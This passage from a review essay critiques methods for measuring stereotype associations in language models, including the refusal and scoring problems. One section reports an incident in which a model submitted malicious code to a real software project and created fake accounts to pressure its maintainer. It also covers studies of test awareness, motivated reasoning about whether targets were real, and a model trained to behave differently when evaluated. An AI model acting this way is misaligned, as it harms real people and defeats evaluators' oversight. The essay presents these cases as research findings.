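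Liu and colleagues used base models for their stories and explanations. These models had not been rewarded for pleasing users, but one word still changed what they wrote about a teacher.

An experiment by Hua and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues describe, comes closer to a demand effect. Hua's team trained a Llama model on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data the code is meant to handle) to its Python code only when someone is evaluating it. The documents only described this behavior, but the model then added type hints when a prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated. Published papers about how chatbots respond to bias tests could have a similar effect, although they are probably a much smaller share of a model's training data.

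Psychologists try to reduce social desirability bias in people by promising confidentiality, which removes a reason to hide. For a model, the promise is only more text, and in the GenPT study the confidential setting even moved most of the changed suicide answers towards lower risk. The direction of a demand effect depends on what usually follows such cues in the training data, so researchers have to measure it for each model and each cue.

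### Seven tasks, from explicit to implicit

*Redirected, Not Removed* is the broadest recent attempt to show that models give approved answers when they recognise a bias test. Kumar and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and two versions of Grok 4.1, with about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias, such as caste, accent and political party. They ordered seven tasks from explicit to implicit, according to how obvious each task's purpose should be. They concluded that models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones.

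Their main measure is a stereotype score, the share of answered prompts for which the model gave the stereotyped answer. These are the scores averaged over the seven models, with each model counting equally:

| Task | Type | Average score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing who gets a role or resource | Explicit | 0.99 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Judging which of two sentences is more plausible | Explicit | 0.54 | 0.16–0.82 |
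| Writing a short comparison or essay | Semi-explicit | 0.61 | 0.32–0.98 |
| Completing a sentence with a set sentiment | Implicit | 0.90 | 0.57–0.99 |
| Filling a blank with one of several groups | Implicit | 0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | Implicit | 0.25 | 0.15–0.38 |
| Assigning two people to roles | Implicit | 0.63 | 0.07–0.98 |

The scores don't support the conclusion. The most explicit task has almost the highest score, and an implicit task has the lowest. Kumar and colleagues also report scores pooled across all answers, which show the same pattern, with 0.980 for the choices about roles and resources and 0.815 for sentence completion. Four of the seven models average higher on explicit tasks than on implicit ones.

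Kumar and colleagues argue that safety training produces the contrast, because it is missing in Grok, which they treat as less aligned. But the explicit and implicit averages differ by 0.123 for the version of Grok that doesn't reason before answering, and by only 0.090 for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of their two main examples of an aligned model. For their other example, GPT-5.4-mini, the averages differ by 0.377, but in the wrong direction, with the explicit average higher.

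Differences in format could explain much of the variation between tasks. In the plausibility task, the first sentence always describes the marginalised person, and choosing it always counts as stereotyped, so a model that tends to choose the second option would look fair. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 on this task, but without a version in the reverse order, we can't tell whether that reflects its associations or a tendency to choose the second option. Kumar and colleagues also treat 0.5 as the unbiased score throughout, although the number of options varies. Random choice would score 0.33 among the three continuations and 0.25 among four castes.

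The scoring is also open to doubt, because GPT-5.4-mini was one of the seven models tested and also judged the essays, the completed sentences and the role assignments. It received the lowest score of any model on all three, but its scores were among the highest on three of the four tasks scored by a fixed rule. It may do better at open-ended writing, or it may be lenient towards text like its own. Two authors checked 150 of its judgements and mostly agreed with them, but that covers only about seven responses per model for each task, too few to reveal favouritism.

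All six authors work at Enkrypt AI, a company that sells security for AI systems and stands to gain from a finding that standard tests miss hidden bias. They have said they will release their prompts and the models' outputs, which should let other researchers rescore the answers with an independent judge.

The study shows that a single format can be very misleading, since the same model can score 0.16 on one task and 0.99 on another. It can't show that the scores differ because the model recognizes a test, since the tasks also differ in wording, number of options, difficulty and scoring. The matched implicit and explicit prompts in Sun and colleagues' *Aligned but Blind* allow a better comparison. It would also help to measure recognition. In Kumar and colleagues' plausibility task, models attached a warning about bias to 39.4% of their responses, which is one sign of recognition. But their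 example of a decision prompt ends with "Respond with only the one word choice", which leaves no room for a warning.

### Refusals are missing data

Much of the argument in *Redirected, Not Removed* depends on refusals. Kumar and colleagues say that safety training suppresses bias on explicit tasks by making models refuse to answer, and the models did refuse decisions more often (16.1%) than sentence completions (9.7%). The stereotype score is hard to interpret because it leaves refusals out.

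Let $s$ be the share of prompts on which a model would give the stereotyped answer if it had to answer. Let $r_s$ be its refusal rate on those prompts, and $r_o$ its refusal rate on the others. The score among answered prompts is

$$\text{score} = \frac{s(1-r_s)}{s(1-r_s) + (1-s)(1-r_o)}.$$

Suppose $s$ is 60%, and the researcher sends 100 prompts.

| Refusals where it leans towards the stereotype | Refusals elsewhere | Answers | Score |
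|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100 | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 60% |
| 80% | 0% | 52 | 23% |
| 0% | 80% | 68 | 88% |

Refusals distort the score unless they are equally common on both kinds of prompt. In the third row, the model refuses when its answer would be stereotyped, so the score makes it appear to favour the opposite of the stereotype. The last row could describe a model that declines when neither option stands out and answers when one seems obvious. This pattern might have produced the near-perfect scores for decisions.

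Refusals explain only some of the missing scores. There were 2,478 decision prompts, but scored answers ranged from 1,361 for GPT-5.4-nano down to 136 for GPT-OSS-120B. Across the seven models, only about 28% of decision prompts led to a scored answer and 16% led to refusals, which leaves more than half of the responses unexplained. The two versions of Grok rarely refused, yet they have only 366 and 402 scored decisions. Perhaps many models gave the fairest answers, "both" or "either", and the study discarded them because a program looking for the name of one group could not score them.

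The missing responses matter most for the comparison that Kumar and colleagues emphasise. GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 on decisions and 0.574 on sentence completion, a difference of 0.426.

| GPT-5.4-mini | Decisions | Sentence completion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 2,478 | 3,767 |
| Scored answers | 1,227 | 3,695 |
| Stereotyped, as a share of scored answers | 100% | 57% |
| Stereotyped, as a share of all prompts | 50% | 56% |

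As a share of all prompts, the difference nearly disappears and reverses. The 50% is a minimum, because some of the unexplained responses may also have been stereotyped. The model refused 23% of the prompts, so the maximum is 77%. The rate for the decision task is therefore between 50% and 77%, which doesn't settle which of the two tasks produced more stereotyping.

Reporting such a range is the simplest remedy. A study can also offer "no preference" as an option, so that a model can decline to choose and still give a valid answer. If a model's token probabilities are available, a researcher can compare the probabilities of the options even when the model would refuse to answer.

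Refusals can be useful evidence if the prompts are otherwise alike. In the fill-in-the-blank task, Kumar and colleagues compared negative descriptions, such as "polluted", with positive ones, such as "pure". Models refused 8.7% of the negative prompts about caste and 1.0% of the positive ones. For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. This comparison holds the format constant, so it is better evidence about safety training than the comparison between tasks. But Kumar and colleagues overstate the result when they write that models refuse to assign negative traits to marginalised groups. Models answered most of the negative prompts, even about race, and when they answered, they nearly always chose the expected group.

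Answers to the fill-in-the-blank prompts can also reflect knowledge as well as attitude, because the instruction is to choose the "most contextually logical" group. If the blank stood for someone whom others excluded and considered polluted, a historian of India might also choose "Chamar", to describe how people treated Chamars. To detect an attitude, the prompt would need a description with no such historical link to the group.

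### Tasks that a model can't do

A model may also fail to show an association because the task is too hard for it. A model that can't follow the format answers more or less at random, which usually produces neutral scores that look unbiased.

The 2024 study *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* measured how this depends on a model's size by comparing 13 base models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, on easier and harder versions of the same tests. In one pair, models completed a pattern of digits either by choosing the next item from a list or by writing it themselves. Another pair repeated Hu and Levy's contrast between direct probabilities and worded questions. Models generally scored lower on the harder versions, and the gap was usually wider in smaller models. This relation with size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities tested.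 In one model with 7 billion weights, the easier versions also revealed abilities earlier in training.

Today's leading models handle such formats easily, but the problem persists in research on associations because much of it uses small open models, whose hidden states researchers can inspect. If a stereotype appears in a 70-billion-parameter model but not in its 8-billion-parameter relative, the smaller model may lack the association or may just be worse at the task. Researchers can test for this by using the same format with uncontroversial content, such as matching "surgeon" and "carpenter" with "scalpel" and "saw". If a model fails this control, its failure to match groups with stereotypes is not evidence that it lacks the association.

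Making a test easy conflicts with hiding its purpose. Choosing from a list is easy, but a list of castes next to the word "polluted" makes the purpose plain. Asking for a story hides the purpose but brings in the conventions of fiction.

### When a model suspects a test

Current models often consider whether they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, privately considered this in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. It did so more often in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of an AI system. Those tests concern dangerous behaviour, and there is less evidence on how often models recognise a test of stereotypes.

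The most detailed study of how a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour was prompted by an accident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

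Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas" in its reasoning. If it took them for characters in an exercise, the attack would mainly be evidence of how it treats fictional people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the episode from the moment before the model submitted the malicious code. They made up to 16 edits to the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks. The edits stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the responses to its actions so that nothing reached the internet.

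In separate sessions, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of its task. After about four edits on average, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But the edits did not change its behaviour, and it attacked in every sample even with all 16. Attacks fell, to 3 of 25 samples, only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack. An explicit instruction changed the behaviour far more than facts that should have led to the same decision.

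Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between the models' answers and actions depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models instead of six.

A question about harm raises the subject of harm, but the task itself may not. Of the runs in which a model attacked, 11% to 57% included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model. So a model's answers may accurately reflect its judgement when asked, yet fail to predict what it does when nobody asks. Similarly, a model that rejects a stereotype in an interview, such as a link between nurses and anxiety, might never evaluate it while writing a story.

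The replay controlled what information was in the model's context, but not whether the model relied on that information. Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments of this kind, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real, and they call this pattern motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model tested. Training that rewards a model for finishing difficult tasks could produce these one-sided errors whether or not the model has anything like a motive.

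Suspicion of a test doesn't always have the same effect. Mythos 5 attacked targets that it suspected were simulated. The later Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be evaluating its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the better behaviour of newer models. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

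Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation. That is sensible for attacks, which a model should avoid if there is any chance that the victim is real. It works less well for stereotypes, since a model may write one because the prompt looks like an exercise that calls for it. In both cases, good behaviour is weak evidence if the model recognised the test.

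A researcher can measure the effect of a suspected test by varying the cues that suggest one. For example, the researcher could request the same story about a nurse with no context, with a note that it is for a hospital newsletter, and with a note that it is for a study of gender bias. If the last version changes the share of nurses who are women, the model responds to that cue, and the size of the change shows how much a suspected test could matter. If nothing changes, the cue may have no effect, or the model may already have treated the plain request as a test. To tell these apart, the researcher can show the model the plain request in a new session and ask what it is probably for.

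## Do text-based and internal measures agree, and which predicts behaviour?

Careful sampling and controls for cues make a text-based measure more trustworthy, but they don't show that it matches anything inside the model. Psychologists can't check for such a match directly in people, because they have no separate record of what a person's mind links with "dog". With an open model, researchers can compare the model's answers with its hidden states and test which better predict its decisions.

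Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared language models' answers with their hidden states. They gave eight post-trained open models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, two word tasks built on the same 5,000 common English nouns, and collected more than 17.5 million trials.

### Turning answers into similarities

In the forced-choice task, the model received a cue and 16 other nouns and had to pick the two most similar or closely related to the cue. Over 313 trials, every other noun on the list appeared once as an option for that cue. In the free-association task, the model received only the cue and named five words, and the researchers repeated this 126 times. Each task produced about 630 responses per cue.

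The responses go into a cue-response matrix, which has a row for each cue and a column for each response. Each cell counts how often the model gave that response to that cue. Here is an invented matrix for three cues:

| Cue | "animal" | "leash" | "forest" | "dog" | "walk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wolf | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| leash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Two cues count as similar if their rows have a high cosine. For "dog" and "wolf", which share the response "animal", it is

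$$\cos(\text{dog}, \text{wolf}) = \frac{4 \times 4}{5 \times 5} = 0.64.$$

"Leash" shares no responses with either of the others, so its cosine with both is 0.

Some responses are common for every cue and say little about any one of them. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore first replaced each count with its positive pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PPMI}(i,j) = \max\left(0, \log \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}\right),$$

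where $P(i,j)$ is the share of all responses that are response $j$ to cue $i$, and $P(i)$ and $P(j)$ are the overall shares of that cue and that response. The value is high when a response is more common for this cue than for cues in general.

The hidden states give a second set of similarities for the same words. A row of counts and a hidden state have different lengths, and their entries don't correspond, so nobody can compare them directly. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the two sets of pairwise similarities instead:

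$$r_\ell = \operatorname{corr}\left(\{S^{\text{hidden}}_\ell(i,j)\}_{i<j},\ \{S^{\text{answers}}(i,j)\}_{i<j}\right)$$

Here $S(i,j)$ is the cosine between words $i$ and $j$, and $\ell$ is the layer. Suppose the hidden states have cosines of 0.6 for dog–wolf, 0.3 for dog–leash and 0.1 for wolf–leash. The values from the answers are 0.64, 0 and 0 for the same pairs. The two sets of values have a correlation of about .92, so the two measures mostly agree on which words are alike.

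For the real data, the researchers sampled 500,000 of the roughly 12.5 million noun pairs. They extracted each noun's hidden states in four contexts: 50 web sentences containing the noun, a question about its meaning, and the instructions for each of the two tasks. They subtracted the average hidden state before computing cosines, because hidden states tend to share a common direction that makes all words look alike.

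### How closely the answers matched

These are the mean correlations with a model's hidden-state similarities, averaged over models, layers and contexts:

| Source of the similarities | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Consensus of the other seven models' hidden states | .74 |
| The model's forced-choice answers | .43 |
| FastText, a static word embedding | .20 |
| The model's free associations | .18 |
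| BERT, an older language model | .11 |

Forced choice recovered a good deal of the model's internal structure from its word choices alone. Free association did slightly worse than FastText, a set of word vectors that contains no information about the model.

Other models' hidden states were the best predictor of a model's hidden states, which suggests that much of what forced choice recovers is common to all the models. Schiekiera and colleagues tested this by fitting a regression on 80% of the nouns and predicting the hidden-state similarities of the rest. FastText, BERT and the consensus together explained 56.9% of the variation ($R^2 = .569$). Adding the model's forced-choice answers increased $R^2$ by .022, and adding its free associations increased it by .002.

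Someone with access to seven other models could learn more about an eighth model's word similarities than someone who asked the eighth model 1.5 million forced-choice questions. The answers still added some information specific to that model, but the gain was small on average and depended on a processing choice. When the researchers didn't subtract the average hidden state, the gain from forced choice fell to .004 and the gain from free association disappeared.

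In another test, a classifier had to identify which of the eight models had produced a word's pattern of similarities. It was right 99.96% of the time with forced choice and 58.7% with free association, compared with 12.5% for guessing. This suggests that forced-choice results are much more specific to each model, but the classifier could be recognising answering habits rather than how the models represent meaning. For instance, a model that often picks the first words on the list would have noisier data and lower similarities throughout, which would identify it.

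### Free association or its scoring?

The researchers' scoring method may partly explain the low figure for free association. Each cue received only about 22 different free associations, in a matrix with some 18,600 columns. In forced choice, each cue received about 610 different words, in a matrix with 5,000 columns. If responses were spread evenly, two forced-choice rows would share about 74 words by chance, compared with 0.03 for two free-association rows.

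Real responses cluster, but many pairs of free-association rows must still share almost no responses. Their cosine is then close to 0 whether the hidden states are moderately similar or completely different. Similarly, in the three-word example, dog–leash and wolf–leash had the same score based on the answers, although "leash" was closer to "dog" in the hidden states.

Other results in the study support this explanation. The researchers compared each word's nearest neighbours in the answers with those in the hidden states. For the five nearest words, the overlap was 20% with forced choice and 18% with free association. Forced choice had a clear lead only with larger neighbourhoods, reaching 29% for the nearest 200 words. Free association was therefore almost as good as forced choice at finding a word's nearest neighbours, but much worse at ranking distant words.

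Compressing the free-association matrix into a few hundred columns that captured its main patterns also improved its agreement with the hidden states, but made little difference to forced choice. The regression used raw counts because PPMI weights would have leaked information about the test words. Free association agrees less well with hidden states when scored by raw counts, so the gain of .002 probably understates the information in the free-association data. Spreading activation, which Abramski and colleagues used to score free associations, might also do better because it counts indirect routes between words.

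Schiekiera and colleagues sampled free associations at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95, which made the data sparser still by reducing the number of rare responses that two rows could share. A correlation of .18 is therefore weak evidence against using free association to find what a model links most strongly with "nurse".

### Linked but unlike

A deeper problem with using this comparison to validate measures of association is that RSA uses only the cosine between rows, which measures similarity. "Dog" and "leash" are strongly associated, but a dog isn't much like a leash. In the example matrix, the 3 in the "dog" row records their association directly, but RSA never compares that number with anything inside the model. The cosine between the two words' rows is 0, even though each word is a common response to the other.

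The forced-choice prompt covered both similarity and association. Its instruction was to pick the words "most similar or closely related", and its worked example picked "cat" and "leash" for "dog". The free-association prompt covered only association. Forced choice may have agreed better with hidden-state similarity partly because its prompt included similarity. To test this, researchers could run both tasks twice, once for similar words only and once for associated words only.

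Most bias research studies associations like dog–leash, such as the link between nurses and women. A better internal comparison would use activation patching to measure how much each occupation raises the probability of "she", then check whether occupations with large effects are also strongly associated with women in the model's text.

It is also unclear which hidden states the text should match. Forced-choice answers had a mean correlation of .35 with hidden states from web sentences and .46 with those from the task instructions. Agreement peaked about 72% of the way through the layers for web sentences and about 30% of the way through for the other three contexts. Individual correlations ranged from .08 for Qwen2.5 7B with web sentences to .55 for Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice instructions. The same answers could therefore look like a good or a poor guide to the model if a researcher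 reported only one context and layer.

Schiekiera and colleagues acknowledge that all of this evidence is correlational. They suggest removing or changing particular activations and checking whether the similarities in the answers shift as predicted.

### From word associations to decisions

Many people who measure bias care less about a model's hidden states than about whether it will treat someone unfairly. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote a word-association task and a decision task, and used them to test eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

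In the word task, the model receives a shuffled list and writes one of two group labels after each word. The bias score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(s_a, X_a)}{N(s_a, X_a) + N(s_a, X_b)} + \frac{N(s_b, X_b)}{N(s_b, X_a) + N(s_b, X_b)} - 1,$$

where $N(s, X)$ is the number of words from set $X$ that received label $s$, and $X_a$ contains the words stereotypically linked with group $a$. In one response, GPT-4 gave "girl" to five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" to five of seven sciences. The score is $5/7 + 5/7 - 1 = 0.43$, on a scale from −1 to 1 with 0 as neutral.

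In the decision task, the model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns them to roles. For example, it describes a married couple, Julia and Ben, and suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. An unbiased model would make the stereotyped assignment half the time.

On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes in each task, but the exceptions differed. The models showed no bias against Asian or Hispanic names in the word task but did in the decision task. Bias also increased with model size only in the word task. Racial associations were strongest with the words "black" and "dark" and weaker with names, so the ambiguity that Sun and colleagues found in "black" is a problem here too.

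Bai and colleagues then compared their word task with a measure based on embeddings. The two correlated at .36 across individual prompts and .72 after averaging by category, and the word task predicted GPT-4's decisions better than the embeddings did. However, the embeddings came from text-embedding-3-small, a separate OpenAI model, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4's answers predict its decisions better than its own hidden states would.

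The design also favoured the word task. For this analysis, GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, because the researchers wanted to pair each association score with a decision, as psychologists do for individual people. In a logistic regression, a one-unit increase in the bias score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If a model with a score of 0 made such decisions 50% of the time, a model with the maximum score of 1 would make them about 73% of the time.

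GPT-4's word assignments were already in the context when it made its decision. A model that has just written "Julia" after "wedding" may give Julia the wedding workshop to stay consistent with its own text. The embedding score had no such influence on the decision. A fairer comparison would run the tasks in separate sessions and take the hidden states from the model that makes the decisions.

The score also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reran the word task with and without reasoning, and reports that reasoning selectively lowered bias. A score obtained without reasoning may therefore poorly predict how a model behaves when it reasons before deciding.

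### A large association with almost no effect

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, measured associations and decisions with separate prompts. The test used Chilean surnames, some of which are concentrated among Santiago's elite. Eight recent models divided 100 probability points among levels of university prestige and among types of secondary school for people with elite, common or rare surnames. The rare surnames were a control, because elite surnames also tend to be rare.

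All eight models gave elite surnames more high-status points than rare ones, and in seven the difference between elite and common surnames was also significant. That difference ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.4 Nano to 62.1 for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

In the decision test, the models scored 192 invented profiles for academic selection, hiring, research fellowships and legal aid. The surname changed while the evidence in each profile stayed the same. In five models, the difference between elite and common surnames fell within a preset limit of 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. These included Gemini 3.6 Flash, despite its very strong association. The only nominally significant difference, 0.095 standard deviations, was in Llama 4 Maverick, which had one of the weakest associations.

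Across the eight models, association and decision effects had a correlation of .20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −.59 to .79, so this figure is almost uninformative. Most of the decision effects were also close to zero, which left little for the associations to predict. Results within individual models are better evidence. In models such as Gemini, a clear link between surname and status had practically no effect on the scores.

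These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Bai and colleagues. Their task gave the model no good reason to choose either workshop for Julia, so a stereotype could easily determine the choice, whereas the Chilean profiles contained relevant evidence and the model judged each person separately. When Bai and colleagues changed their task to yes-or-no questions about one person, GPT-4 was less biased, but its yes-to-no ratio for unfavourable roles was still .85 for members of marginalised groups and .59 for others.

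### Altruism in 24 models

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, made a similar comparison for a trait of the models themselves, altruism. He gave 24 models an association test, a questionnaire and a set of choices. In the association test, the models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "self-interest" and "other-interest". The questionnaire had 15 statements about the models' values and the advice they give. For the choices, the models advised a friend in 17 situations by picking one of two options, such as keeping $100 or donating it.

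| Comparison | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Associations and choices | .22 | −.19 to .57 |
| Self-report and choices | .36 | −.04 to .66 |
| Associations and self-report | .34 | −.06 to .65 |

None of the correlations is significant, and the intervals are too wide to show that the measures are unrelated or that self-report is the better predictor. In an earlier pilot with eight models, the correlation between associations and choices was −.63. The change to .22 shows that a correlation across so few models is weak evidence.

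The association test was also poorly suited to predicting altruism. "Generous" means being concerned with others, and "greedy" means being concerned with oneself, so a completely selfish agent that knew what the words meant would get the highest score. Scores averaged 0.87 out of 1, and 42% of the models scored above 0.9, which left little variation to correlate with behaviour. Grok 4 Fast and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores (0.99 and 0.96), but Grok chose the altruistic option 56% of the time and Claude chose it 85% of the time.

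Andric also emphasises a gap between models' self-reported altruism (77.5%) and how often they acted altruistically (65.6%), but these percentages measure different things. The first is an average rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Moderate agreement with statements about helping others is not a prediction of choosing the altruistic option 77.5% of the time. Measuring overconfidence would require asking models to predict how often they will choose each option.

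### Matching the test to the behaviour

One explanation for weak results like these is the correspondence principle, which Ajzen and Fishbein set out in 1977. It holds that a test predicts behaviour best when the two are equally specific. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, give an example from research on people's responses to a case of workplace discrimination over hair. Attitudes to Afrocentric hair predicted those responses better than general attitudes to Black people did.

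Morehouse and colleagues sort tests of language models into three levels: word associations, decisions in artificial tasks, and natural output of the kind users request. They expect tests at the same level to agree better than tests at different levels. This would explain why models pair "nurse" with Emily and "surgeon" with John but give equal scores to equally good CVs from men and women. Word pairing tests a general link, while rating a CV is a specific task in which the model has information about the candidate, and developers may have trained it to rate CVs fairly.

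Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the principle directly in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, using self-reports from 11 models. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), by several of the same researchers, had found that models' stable self-reported traits did not consistently predict their behaviour. The new study compared a general personality questionnaire with questions about the exact behaviour. For a card game that measures risk-taking, a general item was about being a cautious person, and a specific item was about intending to flip cards carefully in this game.

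When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of .40 with behaviour in three tasks, on risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy. The personality questionnaire's best correlations were only .06 to .07. Specific questions evidently predict behaviour better than broad ones in models too, but they can also influence that behaviour. Models asked to evaluate a policy, such as avoiding losses, tended to adopt it.

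They therefore repeated the test with the questions and the task in separate conversations:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |

The questions did not predict sycophancy once they were out of the model's context. Sycophancy in one setting did not predict sycophancy in the other either, with a correlation of −.02. No test can predict a tendency that changes this much with the conversation. The sycophancy result is direct evidence that a one-prompt design like that of Bai and colleagues can create a relationship that would not appear in separate sessions, although the honesty result shows that some relationships remain.

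Models' answers also predicted behaviour poorly when the questions were written specifically for language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits such as adding disclaimers and refusing harmless requests. The models' answers were highly consistent, but their average correlation with people's ratings of the same models' replies to 20 everyday prompts was only .09. The people agreed reasonably well with judge models (.51), so the ratings contained information about the replies.

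Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of .40, but its confidence interval ran from −.18 to .70. Self-reported caution correlated at −.14 with rated caution, even though caution was the trait people rated most reliably. Most items described general habits, so the test may again have been poorly matched to the situation. The results also show that a model can answer a questionnaire consistently without accurately describing its own behaviour.

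The same mismatch affects bias benchmarks. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that short, artificial tests were no better than chance at identifying the least biased model for realistic long texts. Bias in one realistic use was largely uncorrelated with bias in another. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that earlier studies found little relation between internal bias and behaviour partly because they measured the two differently. Using the same metrics for both, it found that biases in a pretrained model can carry over to later tasks.

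### Changing the association

Correlations can't show whether an association causes a decision. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, retrained three open models to weaken gender associations and measured what happened to later decisions. They used questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Part of the training reduced the squared difference between the two probabilities:

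$$L_{\text{gap}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(p(y_{\text{stereo}} \mid x) - p(y_{\text{anti}} \mid x)\right)^2\right]$$

Other parts made the stereotyped answer less likely and the opposite answer more likely, and kept the model close to its original behaviour on neutral prompts. The researchers then used the models to make predictions from three standard datasets on credit, employment and income. In most settings, the predictions treated men and women more equally, with no significant loss of accuracy.

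This is stronger evidence that associations can affect decisions than a correlation would be. It also fits the correspondence principle, because the training questions and the decisions were both about people's economic circumstances. But retraining changes more than one association. It could have made the models less sensitive to gender in general, which would make their predictions fairer even if the association between women and unpaid loans had never affected those predictions. A useful control would be to weaken gender associations unrelated to money and check whether the credit decisions improve as much.

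### Prediction without explanation

A measure can predict behaviour without revealing what is inside the model. Kocielnik and colleagues, who also used a word-association task to measure implicit bias, found a correlation of −.66 between a model's stated intention to avoid bias and its bias-free answers in separate conversations. A stronger stated intention went with more stereotyping, so the report strongly predicted behaviour, but in the opposite direction from its content. Similarly, GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would give in to pressure without access to Llama's hidden states.

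A measure can also correctly detect an association that has no visible effect on a decision. The surname test found a link between certain names and high status that the names' rarity couldn't explain, but Gemini's scores for applicants hardly changed. A researcher who validated the test only against those scores would have wrongly concluded that Gemini lacked the link.

The right check therefore depends on the claim. Someone choosing a model to screen job applicants needs a test that uses realistic applications, whether or not it reveals anything about hidden states. A claim that a model's weights link nurses with women needs evidence from inside the model, and accurately predicting its hiring decisions isn't enough. Schiekiera and colleagues measured hidden states but no decisions, and Bai and colleagues didn't have hidden states from the model whose decisions they studied. With an open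 model, researchers could measure word associations, hidden states and decisions in separate sessions, then intervene on the hidden states to see whether the associations and decisions change together.

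## Do the methods find associations that were planted on purpose?

When a model's stories, hidden states and decisions give conflicting evidence about an association, researchers can't tell which measure is wrong, because they don't know what the model learned in ordinary training. They can avoid this problem by training a known association into a model and checking which methods find it. The invented biographies that exposed false answers from verbalisers were a small test of this kind.

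### Planting a link and scoring the search

Suppose researchers want to plant a link between beekeepers and Norway. A good test has five steps:

1. They copy one model many times. They train some copies on stories in which most beekeepers are Norwegian, and others on the same stories with the nationalities shuffled. They leave at least one copy untrained.
2. They check that the training worked, using a task that isn't one of the methods under test.
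3. They give the copies code names and pass them to scorers, human or automated, who don't know which is which.
4. The scorers apply one method at a time and report any unusual association they find in each copy.
5. The researchers reveal the key and count hits, misses and false alarms.

The results give two rates:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms} + \text{correct rejections}}$$

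If a method reports Norway for 15 of 20 copies with the link and 3 of 20 without it, the hit rate is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 15%. The untrained copy shows what the method reports about the original model, and the shuffled copies show the effect of training on many stories about beekeepers. Scorers who knew the key might interpret any description of water as a fjord.

The check in step 2 matters because if training didn't plant the association, a method that finds nothing hasn't failed. For example, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 sets of bad data. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed. Its rate of bad behaviour went from 13.5% to 13.7%. They suspect that their training method reached too little of this model's unusual architecture.

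### A broad link inferred from eight questions

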